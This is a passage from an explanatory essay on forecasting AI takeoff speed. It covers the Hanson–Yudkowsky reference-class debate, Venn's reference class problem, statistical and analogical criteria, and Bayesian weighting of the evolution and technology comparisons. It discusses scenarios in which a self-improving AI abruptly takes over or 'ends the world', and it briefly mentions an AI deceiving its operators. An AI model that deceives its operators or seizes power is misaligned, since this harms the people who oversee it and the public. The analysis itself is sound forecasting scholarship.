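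One reply, based on Christiano's reasoning, is that developers could use extra speed, size or copying to make up for a weak algorithm, so useful but flawed versions should appear well before human level. Byrnes answers that a gradual takeoff needs an obstacle that is slow to remove and that keeps an AI below superhuman ability while allowing it to do impressive work. He can't think of one. He compares the new kind of AI to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. According to Byrnes, getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, and getting it far beyond that took very little more.

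The comparison helps Byrnes less than it seems, since businesses and scientific theories lack a board game's fixed rules and unambiguous winner. The brain's compact design is also weak evidence about how much work it would take to turn a poor version of its algorithm into a good one. The basic code for a transformer is short too, yet developers have spent years and many billions of dollars improving the models built on it. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes says that people exaggerate these algorithmic improvements, and that the ones that did occur resulted from language models' dependence on data and computing, which a brain-like algorithm wouldn't share. Nobody can test that until someone builds a weak version of the algorithm and tries to improve it.

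## The charge of reference class tennis

Nobody has a weak superhuman AI to study, so people who argue about takeoff look to past cases and disagree about how much they can learn from them. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in November 2008, before they had said much about AI itself. Their posts and comments appear together in Hanson and Yudkowsky.

### The mouse, the hammer and the hemlock

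Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. The nearest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computers. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed without displacing anybody. Hanson asked why a small AI project should expect to do better. Yudkowsky found it "flabbergasting" that anyone would compare Engelbart's mouse with a self-improving AI.

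In "The Weak Inside View", Yudkowsky says engineers could calculate the path of the first Moon rocket before launch because they could predict each part precisely. A student estimating when she will finish an essay should instead check when she finished earlier ones, since the causes are much the same each time and she is probably too optimistic. Yudkowsky thinks neither method works when the underlying causes have changed a great deal, because people then argue about which past cases count. For such problems he recommends the "weak inside view", which means reasoning about the causes and drawing only rough conclusions, and only where nearly all the considerations point the same way.

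His example was Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. In 2008 he would not have bet against anyone who extended the trend to 2015. But the trend depends on human engineers, who all think at roughly the same speed. If minds a million times faster took over the work, he was sure that progress would speed up, though he wouldn't say by how much. He admitted that he couldn't think of a past case where this kind of reasoning had competed with a simple extrapolation. The weak inside view therefore had no track record, whereas a good track record is the main reason to trust the outside view about essays.

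In "Abstraction, Not Analogy", Hanson replied that every comparison keeps some features and ignores the rest, and that the right features depend on the question. To work out how hard a hammer hits, you need its length, the mass of its head and how much energy it loses in recoil. To decide whether it would look good on a wall, you need its texture and colours, so comparing it with a mask is useful for decorating but not for packing a toolbox. Hanson claimed that economists who study innovation and growth had found useful features for thinking about machine minds, and that the arrivals of humans, farming and industry are similar in those features.

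Yudkowsky asked in his next post, "Whence Your Abstractions?", how anyone picks the features. You could predict that hemlock will kill Socrates from the deaths of other people who drank it, or from the chemistry of hemlock and nerves. The chemistry would be enough even if nobody had ever drunk it. He noted that Hanson's examples all examine the hammer directly, so they don't show that anyone can learn about AI from farming. Hanson had also said that how hard a hammer is to carry in a toolbox depends on its volume and mass. A thin pin ten feet long has little of either but is very awkward to pack, and you notice that shape matters only when you picture packing it. Yudkowsky concluded that choosing the features already takes causal reasoning, and that using one word for both farming and self-improving AI settles most of the argument in advance.

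But the hemlock example also helps Hanson. A chemist who predicts Socrates' death uses a causal model based on how molecules have behaved in countless other cases. The model is trustworthy because molecules behave the same way in new arrangements. To forecast AI takeoff as confidently, someone would need facts about minds or economies that still hold when machines do the thinking, and neither man had any as reliable as chemistry.

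Hanson relied on his growth pattern less than the exchange suggests. He thought there was a quarter to a half chance that the pattern would not continue roughly as before. He put the chance of a single hand-coded AI suddenly going from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 per cent, and he thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10 per cent. Even if this could happen only if the pattern failed, Hanson must have put its chance at less than 4 per cent given such a failure. Much of his confidence therefore came from his other beliefs about innovation.

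### How the phrase arose

Hanson and Yudkowsky had already had a version of this argument by email. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) responded to Yudkowsky's claim that there is no outside view of when AI will arrive. Hanson had proposed collecting past predictions of events that forecasters called unprecedented, and counting how often and how soon the events happened. Yudkowsky objected that people who invent a reference class after forming an opinion will choose one that suits the opinion. He asked why Hanson didn't use predictions about technology instead, or predictions by people whose names end in N. Hanson answered that inside-view forecasts are so often bad that even a crude outside view usually improves on them.

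Yudkowsky was using the phrase "reference class tennis" by November 2009, in a comment on *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, a post by the blogger taw (2009). taw had asked how to classify climate science, and thought it was probably right if classed as mainstream science, much more likely to be wrong if classed as highly politicised science, and almost certainly wrong if classed as a scientific prediction of doom. taw gave these rates without counting any cases, and several readers disputed them, but better figures would not settle which class to use. Yudkowsky remarked that many disputes between would-be rationalists end in reference class tennis, in which each side keeps returning the case to its own preferred class. He advised people to look inside the thing itself. Another reader pointed out that bears are land mammals, most of which are harmless, and also predators, most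 of which are dangerous, to which taw replied that most predators are tiny insects.

Yudkowsky (2010) made the fullest version of the complaint three months later, in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. He noted that taw grouped the idea of an intelligence explosion with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have supposedly never come true, while Hanson grouped it with farming and industry. He then proposed his own class, very large changes in how the search for good designs works, which includes the origin of life and the arrival of human designers. This class implies that people who expect things to go on much as before will look far too cautious.

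He didn't claim that his reference class was better. If an AI races ahead of everyone, people will say afterwards that it resembled the origin of life. If the whole economy speeds up, they will say it resembled agriculture, and if nothing happens, they will compare the forecasts to the prophecies of Daniel. He would rather stop arguing over reference classes and reason about causes, even if he can then make only vague predictions.

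Yudkowsky contrasts these classes with the experiments that gave the outside view its reputation. In one, Japanese students expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline and actually finished 1 day before. When asked about similar work in the past, they said they had finished it 1 day before the deadline. A forecaster here has many earlier essays to go on, and the next one differs from them no more than they differ from one another, like balls from the same barrel in Yudkowsky's comparison.

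The experiments also give a reason to ignore further details. Researchers asked one group of people for highly specific plans for their Christmas shopping, and that group expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Another group, asked just for an estimate, expected to finish 4 days before. Both groups finished about 3 days before, so the detailed plans made the estimates worse. In June 2008 Hanson had told readers to expect "excuses" for treating the next growth transition as an exception. Yudkowsky complained that Hanson had borrowed this distrust of details from experiments on homework and shopping, which don't show that thinking about how AI works makes forecasts of takeoff worse.

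Hanson found this unfair, since he had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's arguments and had never said that one projection settled the matter. Yudkowsky accepted that Hanson didn't usually try to end the conversation, but they still disagreed about whose categories to trust. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson later quoted another version of the complaint, in which Yudkowsky called farming and industry Hanson's "one true analogy". Hanson denied having one and claimed only a weak starting estimate. He said he preferred categories that a research community had already tested on real problems.

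Hanson trusts economists' sense of what speeds up growth because they have built many formal models of it and applied them to many countries and periods. Yudkowsky's reference class depends on his own judgment of which changes to the search for good designs are basic. Hanson allowed that a mature science of AI self-improvement could change how economists think about growth, but until somebody had observed such improvement, he wanted economics to mainly shape how people think about AI self-improvement. This is a sensible way to guard against invented categories. However, economists have tested their categories on economies in which humans did the inventing, and Yudkowsky mainly worries about what happens when humans no longer do it.

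### When the process behind a trend changes

In his 2013 report on the returns to intelligence, Yudkowsky called this worry the Lucas critique, after the economist Robert Lucas. Lucas argued in 1976 that a pattern in past data may break down when policy changes, because the people who produced the pattern will change their behaviour.

Suppose unemployment has been 6 per cent in years when prices rose by 2 per cent, and 4 per cent in years when they rose by 5 per cent. The government might decide to keep inflation at 5 per cent permanently to hold unemployment at 4 per cent. But the pattern may have depended on prices rising faster than people expected. Wages then lagged behind, so workers were cheaper and firms hired more people. Once workers expect 5 per cent inflation, they ask for higher wages to match, and unemployment drifts back towards 6 per cent.

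Moore's Law could fail in a similar way. Imagine that engineers run as software on the chips they design, so that each doubling of the transistor count also doubles the speed at which they think. If only thinking takes time, the doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, and the whole series would fit into 4 years unless physical limits stopped it. But if building and testing take one year of each cycle, however fast the engineers think, the doublings take 2 years, 18 months, 15 months and so on, and never less than a year. The Lucas critique is therefore a reason to doubt the old rate, but a forecaster can't estimate the new one without knowing what limits progress.

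Lucas was criticising models that track totals such as unemployment without describing the choices behind them, so his argument doesn't count against every use of past cases. It is weaker against Hanson's growth pattern, because foragers, farmers and manufacturers produced growth in very different ways, yet his estimates of the three speed-ups are similar in size. But there are only three cases, and the estimate for humans rests on a doubtful comparison with animal brains.

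The comparison with human evolution is more open to challenge, since natural selection plays no part in how companies build AI. Yudkowsky tries to avoid the problem by using hominids as evidence about how hard it is to improve minds, which he thinks depends partly on the nature of minds. Christiano replies that evolution was barely selecting for usefulness. This is in effect a Lucas critique, since a search with a different aim might have produced a different record of progress.

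### Counted cases and loose analogies

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the *AI 2027* project, thinks the term "outside view" has done more harm than good. His *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) lists things he had heard people call by that name, including extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts or markets, correcting for a suspected bias, and doubting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. The term originally had a much narrower meaning. In a 1993 work cited by the EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo used it to mean predicting from similar past cases.

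Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20 per cent of uses of the term "outside view" still involved a reference class. He worried that the good record of counting similar cases made people trust other habits that had no such record, and he asked people to drop the term and say what they were actually doing. Someone had told him that nobody has seen an AI takeoff, so any attempt to understand it must use outside views. He thought this was backwards, because counting similar cases works best when there are plenty of earlier takeoffs.

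He treats an analogy as a reference class held to lower standards, so it may have few cases and weak similarities. In one of his sample sentences, the speaker is torn between thinking of AI as a technology and as a new intelligent species. By his standards, most of the dispute over takeoff is an exchange of analogies. He doesn't object to analogies as long as nobody presents them as forecasts from a class of similar cases.

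One reviewer thought a ban went too far, because people misuse many good words. The reviewer also said that contrasting inside and outside views had often improved their own judgment. Another reader kept both terms, using "outside" for reasoning from patterns and "inside" for reasoning from mechanisms, but agreed that calling Hanson's growth transitions an outside view had overstated the argument's strength. Kokotajlo called the milder advice sensible but stood by his own.

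By Kokotajlo's standards, the record that AI Impacts collected comes closest to a real reference class. It covers 38 trends and measures every jump in the same way, though the researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. Hanson's class has two or three transitions, and the hominid argument relies on one lineage. But even with many cases, a forecaster still needs a reason to put AI in the same class.

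### One patient, two records

Philosophers have known about this difficulty since the nineteenth century. John Venn discussed it in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. He imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is an Englishman with tuberculosis, and he wants to know whether to go.

Even if both records are accurate, Madeira could help everyone like Smith or nobody like him. Suppose that each record covers 1,000 people, and that 50 consumptive Englishmen are in both. All 50 could be among the 100 Englishmen who escaped harm, or all 50 could be among the 100 consumptives who got no benefit.

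Smith would do better with a record limited to consumptive Englishmen, but it would contain far fewer people. If he also limited it to men of his age, occupation and habits, it would soon contain only him. In his work on probability, Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. Wesley Salmon later preferred the broadest class that no relevant factor divides further.

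AI takeoff is in a worse position than Smith. The table lists four classes that people in this debate have put it in.

| Class | Past cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs in the coming of a new world | Many, but taw gave no list | None came true, according to taw |
| Technological trends that AI Impacts studied | 38 | 12 had a large, robust jump |
| Hanson's shifts to a faster growth mode | 3 | Growth sped up more than fiftyfold each time |
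| Yudkowsky's changes in how the search for designs works | 2 | Earlier trends gave no warning, in his view |

Venn's two records both describe whether people's health improved, but the classes in the table describe different outcomes. The first class covers whether something happened at all, the technological class whether a measured trend jumped, Hanson's class how fast an economy grew, and Yudkowsky's class whether anyone could have seen the change coming. Even with perfect data, a forecaster couldn't combine them without first deciding which question to ask.

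Alan Hájek argued in a 2007 paper, "The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too", that the problem also affects people who don't estimate probabilities by counting cases. He went through the main accounts of probability, including the view that it measures a person's degree of belief. He concluded that any account informative enough to guide decisions has its own version of the problem, and that the accounts that avoid it are too uninformative to do so. If a probability is merely whatever someone happens to believe, for example, nobody else has a reason to act on it.

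Hájek thinks part of the problem disappears once we accept that every probability is relative to some description. Smith's recovery has one probability given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis, but none that is independent of every description. Smith still has to decide whether to get on the boat, though, and Hájek concedes that the problem of which probability he should act on remains.

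His argument suggests that Yudkowsky may not avoid the problem of choosing a reference class by turning to causal reasoning. Someone who predicts that a self-improving AI will improve rapidly has already described it as a process that feeds its output back into itself. Nuclear reactors and savings accounts both fit that description, but savings accounts grow slowly. The causal forecaster therefore has to say which feedback processes are relevantly similar to AI, just as Hanson has to say which transitions are.

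### Whether anyone can stop playing

The charge applies to both sides. Yudkowsky calls his comparison with human evolution causal reasoning, but he has only one lineage, and many of his claims about why it succeeded are guesses. Christiano has many more cases, but the boundary of his reference class is flexible. He expects smooth progress in fields where many people work, because they find the easy gains early. One critic pointed out that whether many people work in a field depends on how the field is defined. Hardly anyone was building aeroplanes when the Wright brothers flew, but plenty of people were working on flight if balloons and airships count. If one company's unusual method led to an abrupt takeoff, a defender of Christiano could say that few people had been working on that method, even though many were working on AI.

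Christiano can limit the freedom to choose a reference class by fixing its boundary in advance. He said that rapid, unpredictable leaps make up a very small share of technological progress by any measure, which researchers could check. taw had noted that the outside view works best when everyone agrees on the class beforehand, as planners of public projects can. Participants in the takeoff debate usually know which answer a class will give before they choose it. Yudkowsky accused Hanson of this on a different topic, contact with aliens, where Hanson took earlier contacts between peoples as the obvious comparison. Yudkowsky asked why Hanson didn't extend the trend towards more peaceful contact as technology improved, when he expected AIs to trade with people for much the same reason.

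Some people would therefore drop both comparisons and study AI directly. A reader of one of Yudkowsky's later complaints objected that this also chooses a reference class, namely things that people understand best by examining the details. That class includes Moon rockets, but also the shopping plans that made people's forecasts worse. taw doubted that the weak inside view does better than chance, and Hanson suggested collecting past disputes and checking which style of reasoning had been right. He admitted that this would itself be an outside view of the question.

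Others would use several classes at once. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that political experts who drew on many ideas forecast better than those who relied on one big idea, and the same might be true of people forecasting AI takeoff. But Kokotajlo warns against a common version of this advice, in which people add up some outside views and some inside views using intuitive weights. He says that Tetlock didn't recommend this and that forecasting tournaments don't support it.

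Averaging also leaves room to argue about which reference classes to count. Suppose a forecaster thinks that the record of technology implies a 15 per cent chance of an abrupt takeoff, economic history 50 per cent and human evolution 80 per cent. The average is about 48 per cent. A colleague might count software and computer chips as separate classes from other technology, each also at 15 per cent, which would lower the average to 35 per cent, though neither of them has learned anything new about AI. To justify one average over the other, they would need to know how much the technological classes overlap and how closely AI resembles each of them, which the two sides already disputed.

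## Criteria for choosing between the two comparisons

A forecaster has to either choose one reference class or decide how to weight several. Lawyers, statisticians and philosophers have proposed rules for the same problem in other fields. For a rule to be useful in the takeoff debate, people who hope for different answers would have to reach the same one by applying it.

### The narrowest class with enough data

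Reichenbach's rule is to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. This seems to favour technology, because AI Impacts measured 38 trends, while the human lineage is a single case and provides no statistics. The two AI trends among the 38 form a narrower class, but two cases are too few to give a rate, so a forecaster following the rule would use all 38.

However, the rule works best when one class contains the other, as tunnels include railway tunnels. *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* (Franklin, 2010) describes a harder case that AI researchers call the Nixon Diamond. Quakers are usually pacifists, Republicans usually aren't, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Neither class contains the other, so a forecaster would have to look for records of Republican Quakers. The equivalent for AI would be the class of engineered things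 on the way to general intelligence, and AI is its only member.

Reichenbach's rule also favours whatever people happened to record. A forecaster in 1909 who wanted to predict how fast anyone could cross the Atlantic in ten years would have found records only for passenger liners. The rule would have led to a forecast slightly above the liners' speed at the time, without accounting for the aeroplane.

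### Choosing a class as a statistician chooses a model

*Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (Cheng, 2009) proposes a more exact method for use in court. Its example is a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and tries to show that the spill doubled her risk. Her lawyers compare her with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer. The other side compares her with smokers, because she smokes. Suppose her risk after the spill was 4 in 1,000. If her risk without the spill was 1 in 1,000, the spill quadrupled it, but if it was 3 in 1,000, the spill raised it by only a third, and she would probably lose.

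Cheng treats choosing a reference class as the same problem as choosing a curve to fit a set of points. Suppose a researcher plots students' grades against the hours they study. A wavy curve will pass closer to the points than a straight line, but partly by following accidents in the data, so it may predict the next group of students less well. A very narrow class has the same problem as the wavy curve, and a very broad one leaves out differences that matter. Statisticians already have scores for striking this balance, and Cheng wants courts to use them to choose reference classes.

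One common score, devised by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, measures how badly a model fits the data and adds 2 for every number the model estimates. A lower score is better. The table applies the score to 40 made-up technologies, 12 of which jumped. The misfit is minus twice the logarithm of the probability that the estimated rates give to the observed outcomes.

| Grouping | Jumps | Misfit | Rates to estimate | Score |
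|---|---|---|---|---|
| One class | 12 of 40 | 48.9 | 1 | 50.9 |
| By investment | 3 of 20 with heavy investment, 9 of 20 without | 44.4 | 2 | 48.4 |
| By first letter of the name | 5 of 20 from A to M, 7 of 20 from N to Z | 48.4 | 2 | 52.4 |

Grouping by investment improves the fit enough to justify the extra rate. Grouping by first letter improves it slightly, as almost any split will, but worsens the score. Yudkowsky once asked Hanson why he didn't use predictions by people whose names end in N. A score like this gives a reason to reject such a grouping without relying on it seeming absurd.

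The method needs many cases with known outcomes, and the comparison with human evolution has only one. Suppose we add the human lineage to the 38 trends that AI Impacts studied and count it as a jump. If humans and technologies form one class, 13 of the 39 trends jumped and the score is 51.6. If humans form their own class, the score is 51.4. These scores are too close to show whether human evolution belongs in the same class as the technologies, even if we accept that a species and a technology can jump in the same sense.

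Cheng says that nobody knows how to find the single best model of anything, but a court only has to decide which side has offered the better reference class. He develops the proposal at greater length in *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* (2009), the essay Franklin was answering. The takeoff debate also has two sides, but nobody has to rule for either, and both reference classes may be bad.

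Having many cases also makes bad predictions easier to detect and correct. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) considers models that make predictions about huge numbers of people, for users such as insurers and hospitals. It argues that scale makes the reference class problem easier, whereas critics had feared that an arbitrary choice of class would do more harm at that scale. Suppose one model gives each of 1,000 patients a 60 per cent chance of recovery, and another gives the same patients 5 per cent. Once the hospital counts the recoveries, it will find that at least one model is badly wrong, and that model's owners can correct it. Nobody can check predictions about AI takeoff this way, because it will happen at most once.

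### Whether the similarity produced the outcome

Another kind of rule looks at causes, so it is better suited to a class of one. The philosopher Paul Bartha, in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), requires two things of a good argument from analogy. The features that the two cases share must be clearly connected to the predicted outcome in the known case, and there must be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new one. For example, suppose a drug relieves pain in mice by blocking a receptor on their nerves. If people have the receptor too, the drug will probably work on them. It doesn't matter that both species have hair, and if people lack the receptor, the argument fails however similar the species are in other ways.

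Whether the comparison with human evolution passes this test depends on what made humans powerful. If the cause was a modest change to an already capable brain, as Yudkowsky believes, something similar could happen in an AI. If natural selection suddenly began to favour skills it had neglected, as Christiano believes, the comparison holds only if AI companies have been neglecting usefulness, and they haven't. *Refining the Evolutionary Analogy to AI* (Berglund 2020) draws on evolutionary anthropology to argue that the cause was mainly a shift from genetic to cultural improvement, rather than greater individual intelligence. If so, greater intelligence alone would not let AI repeat the human jump without a comparable change in how AI improves.

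The comparison with technology does better on Bartha's test, though not perfectly. Christiano's causal explanation for smooth progress is that weaker versions of a useful product make money and competitors look for every easy gain. AI companies clearly compete in this way, but it is uncertain whether competition made past technologies progress smoothly. AI Impacts' record fits that explanation but has too few relevant trends to establish it.

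Bartha's test can't be used to choose between the comparisons without further evidence, but it does identify what to argue about. Fossils, breeding experiments and studies of animal learning could all provide evidence about why humans succeeded, whereas no experiment could show that AI "is" a new species.

### Three levels of comparison

According to a 2021 Effective Altruism Forum survey, described as exploratory by its author, who has a background in experimental physics, most evolutionary analogies have the same form: evolution had some property, AI development is similar enough to evolution, and so AI takeoff will probably have a similar property. People spend most of their effort on the first step, but the argument is most likely to fail at the second.

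The survey sorts the comparisons into levels by combining a scheme by the neuroscientist David Marr with Byrnes's distinction between outer and inner algorithms. It adds a level for effects, which an observer could notice without knowing how either algorithm works. The outer level includes the fact that natural selection kept changing what it favoured. The inner level includes the fact that a human brain has about 10^15 connections, while the largest AI models of 2021 had about 10^13 adjustable numbers. The effects level includes the fact that humans outstripped chimpanzees in a few million years.

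Separating the levels is useful because similarity at one doesn't guarantee similarity at another. Elephants and pilot whales, for example, have many neurons but have not built cities. This matters because takeoff is a question about effects.

The boundary between the levels depends on what counts as the outer algorithm. Like Byrnes, the survey treats human researchers as the outer algorithm, whereas in the sharp left turn argument it is gradient descent. Anyone who uses the levels to settle the dispute must first choose between these two versions, and Byrnes and Soares disagree about that choice.

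The survey also gives each proposed similarity or difference a score from 1 to 5 for confidence that it is real. Among the similarities, the speed of the human rise and the existence of thresholds both get 4, and cumulative culture gets 3. Among the differences, changing selection pressures get 4. The order in which skills appeared gets 1, though language came late in human evolution and early in the development of AI. The advantages of software over brains, such as quick copying, faster signals, unlimited size and access to its own code, get 5. The survey labels this last score "uncertainty", presumably by mistake.

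Adding up these scores would be a mistake, because they measure how real a likeness is and not how much it matters for takeoff. Thresholds, for example, score a 4. Biologists know of thresholds in the number of toes that guinea pigs grow, where small genetic differences add up without visible effect until their total passes a certain level and an extra toe appears. But according to the survey, this is a small change in one species and is little evidence of whether intelligence has a threshold.

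Differences between AI development and human evolution do not always favour the comparison with technology. Selection pressures changed during human evolution, whereas AI developers aim at usefulness throughout, which makes a gradual takeoff more likely. The advantages of software over brains are an even clearer difference, but they suggest that AI could improve much more abruptly than hominids did.

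The survey treats evolutionary analogies as reasonable when used to show that something is plausible, and takes no strong position on how much weight they deserve next to economic arguments. The LessWrong discussion *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* includes a defence of giving them some weight, which lists basic facts about AI training that the comparison gets right. For example, a model can fit its training data too closely and fail on new data, just as a species can adapt so well to one habitat that it does badly elsewhere. Most of these facts, however, concern outer algorithms and what they produce. None concerns the speed or continuity of progress, and engineers knew most of them without help from biology.

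### Seven structural criteria

Another approach breaks each comparison into features that people can check without first deciding which comparison is right. The table lists seven such structural criteria, most of which come from arguments by Christiano, Ngo, Pope and Yudkowsky.

| Criterion | Evolution | Ordinary technology | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the process aim at the ability that people are measuring? | Hardly. Selection favoured offspring, and technical ability was a side effect | Usually, for a product's main purpose | Partly. Companies compete on usefulness but train models on proxies |
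| Does the process look ahead? | No | Yes | Developers do, gradient descent doesn't |
| Do intermediate versions attract investment? | No. A useful variant spreads, but nobody puts extra resources behind it | Usually, unless the product is useless below some threshold | Yes |
| Does each generation inherit what the last one learned? | Only where a species has culture | Yes | Yes for weights, code and research, often not for what a model learns in use |
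| Does the product improve the process that makes it? | Hardly, before culture | Sometimes, as when computers help to design computers | Yes, and increasingly |
| Does a key input grow exponentially? | No | Rarely, though computer chips are an exception | Yes, computing power |
| Does anyone understand the parts? | No | Mostly | The code well, the weights poorly |

Some of these features affect whether takeoff would be continuous and others affect only its speed, depending largely on whether the feature changes along the way. Suppose an ability grows by 20 per cent a year when nothing learned is inherited, and doubles every year when what is learned is inherited. If inheritance is there from the start, the ability doubles every year and the trend is visible throughout. If inheritance begins after five years, the ability has risen from 1 to about 2.5 by then. A forecaster who extends that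 trend expects about 6 by year ten, but the ability reaches about 80. Inheritance makes progress fast in both cases but causes a discontinuity only in the second.

This explains why inheritance, which Pope sees as the main reason for the human jump, mostly affects the speed of AI progress rather than its continuity. Developers have always kept their models' weights and code, so past progress already reflects its effects. Inheritance could still affect continuity if models began to keep what they learn during use, which would be a change.

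Exponential growth in computing power is also mainly about speed, because the growth is easy to extrapolate. The exception is Ngo's case, in which a missing idea makes all the accumulated computing power useful at once. The self-improvement criterion is harder to classify. AI systems have begun to help build their successors, and the effect on continuity depends on whether their share of the work rises gradually or suddenly. If it rises gradually, progress could become extremely fast without ever departing far from its recent trend.

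What the process aims at affects whether progress is continuous, but the answer depends on what is measured. In the 2021 survey's example, manufacturers first produced LEDs around 1960, and their efficiency rose sharply in the 1990s. A plot of LED efficiency would show a sharp break, but a plot of the most efficient lamps of any kind would show a fairly smooth rise, because older lamps had been improving all along. Christiano's argument is about the second kind of measure, since buyers want light and don't care where it comes from. If the danger from AI comes from an ability no customer is paying for, such as deceiving its operators, the smooth overall curve is less reassuring.

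The investment criterion has the clearest connection to continuity, and by this criterion AI strongly resembles ordinary technology. According to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had annualized revenue of over $2.5 billion in early February 2026, nine months after its release. Claude Code makes mistakes and needs supervision, so it is the sort of imperfect product that Christiano expected to make money before anything better existed. In human evolution, a slightly better brain gave a hominid a few more children, but nobody responded by investing more in improving brains.

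But a sudden rush of investment could itself break a trend. Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes a model that Davidson published in January 2023. In the model, computing power for training grows at its existing rate until a "wakeup time", when everyone realises how important AI is and investment rises sharply. Davidson guessed that this would happen around 2034, which Alexander already thought far too late. If computing power had been growing fourfold a year and then grew tenfold in the year after the wakeup, it would make about 20 months' progress in 12, putting it about 8 months ahead of the trend. That would hardly count as a jump by AI Impacts' standards, though several such years in a row would put AI well ahead of earlier forecasts.

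People disagree about whether a lack of understanding makes progress more or less continuous. Ngo expects it to make developers find important ideas late. A reply to him on the AI Alignment Forum, under the heading *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, finds this strange. It argues that better understanding lets people discover fundamental new ideas, and gives nuclear weapons as a case where this led to a jump. The reply predicts a continuous takeoff even if developers were as blind as evolution, provided they kept judging AI systems by how useful they were.

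Both comparisons can be right because they describe different jumps. The atomic bomb was a large jump that some people foresaw, because physicists who understood fission could work out in advance that it would be thousands of times as powerful as TNT. Developers who stumble on an important idea might cause a smaller jump that nobody foresaw. Foresight lets an engineer skip a useless intermediate stage that evolution could never cross, which makes abrupt changes easier, but it also lets the engineer plan a series of useful products, which makes them rarer.

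AI therefore resembles technology in the feature that matters most for a gradual forecast, and evolution in how poorly anyone understands the finished product. It has gone further than nearly any precedent in either class in self-improvement and the growth of its inputs. Counting the matching rows would repeat the mistake of adding up the survey's scores, since Bartha's test gives no weight to a match that had nothing to do with the outcome. The choice of rows isn't neutral either, because participants in the debate thought of most of these criteria while defending a forecast. A critic could also ask why the list leaves out the limits that factories and laboratories place on AI.

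### Weighing the two comparisons together

A forecaster who can't choose between the two reference classes can give each one a weight. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the comparison with human evolution implies a 60 per cent chance of a discontinuous jump in AI and the record of technology implies 5 per cent. If she thinks evolution has a 20 per cent chance of being the right guide and technology an 80 per cent chance, her overall estimate is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 5, or 16 per cent.

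She can then update the weights as evidence comes in. Suppose AI improves smoothly for several years, which she thinks had a probability of 0.2 if evolution is the right guide and 0.9 if technology is. Multiplying her weights of 0.2 for evolution and 0.8 for technology by these probabilities gives 0.04 and 0.72. Dividing both by their sum, 0.76, gives new weights of about 0.05 and 0.95, and her estimate falls to about 8 per cent.

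Other people could follow the same steps and reach a very different figure because they started with different weights.

| Starting weight on evolution | Chance of a jump before the evidence | Chance of a jump after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 6.3% |
| 0.2 | 16% | 7.9% |
| 0.5 | 32.5% | 15% |
| 0.8 | 49% | 30.9% |

After seeing the same evidence, a person who first gave the evolution comparison a weight of 0.8 still thinks a jump is about four times as likely as a person who gave it 0.2 does. Three independent observations of the same strength would bring their estimates closer, to about 7 and 5 per cent. But several years of progress in one industry are not independent observations, because they all depend on the same companies, methods and supply of chips.

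They would also have to agree on how surprising the evidence was, and people who disagree about the weights usually disagree about this too. Someone who believes in Yudkowsky's last gear expects smooth progress until the gear is in place. He would put the probability of smooth progress at 0.9 under both comparisons, so seeing it would not change his estimate. A forecaster who started at 16 per cent and put the probability of smooth progress at 0.7 under the evolutionary comparison would drop only to 14.

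The figures for each class are as open to dispute as the weights. For technology, AI Impacts' rough upper bound was 32 per cent. If the forecaster used that instead of 5 per cent, her estimate would start at 38 per cent and fall only to 33 per cent after the evidence. This would change her estimate more than raising her starting weight on evolution from 0.2 to 0.5.

Two weights that add up to 1 also assume that one of the comparisons is right. Suppose she instead gives 0.15 to evolution, 0.6 to technology and 0.25 to the possibility that neither is any guide to AI. Evolution and technology then contribute 12 percentage points to her estimate of the chance of a jump. She has no record from which to estimate that chance if neither comparison applies, so this case could add anything from 0 to 25 points, for a total between 12 and 37 per cent.

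## What AI development up to 2026 shows about each comparison

Evidence can favor one comparison over the other only if they predict different things. In late 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for such differences and found very few. Yudkowsky summed up his story as business as usual until the world starts to end sharply, and Christiano's as smooth growth that ends the world smoothly. In both stories, AI follows its recent trends for now, so both men would make similar forecasts for the next few years.

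Looking back at past AI advances didn't resolve the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts protein shapes, had surprised people who expected gradual progress. Christiano replied that AlphaGo was unsurprising and that GPT-3 was much closer to his expectations than to Yudkowsky's.

GPT-3 could support either comparison. Its skill at predicting the next piece of text fit the trend from earlier models. But it could also learn new tasks from a few examples, and hardly anyone had predicted at what point on that trend this ability would appear. Yudkowsky thought that people want to know when humans will land on the Moon, and that a smooth trend in brain size wouldn't tell them.

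### The forecasts on record

In "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano forecast that weaker AI will make world output grow by perhaps 50 per cent a year, probably years before AI is powerful enough to double output in a year. Yudkowsky expects output to stay on trend until an AI ends the world, because he thinks output tends to return to its old path after almost any disturbance. AI hasn't yet reached the stage where these forecasts differ.

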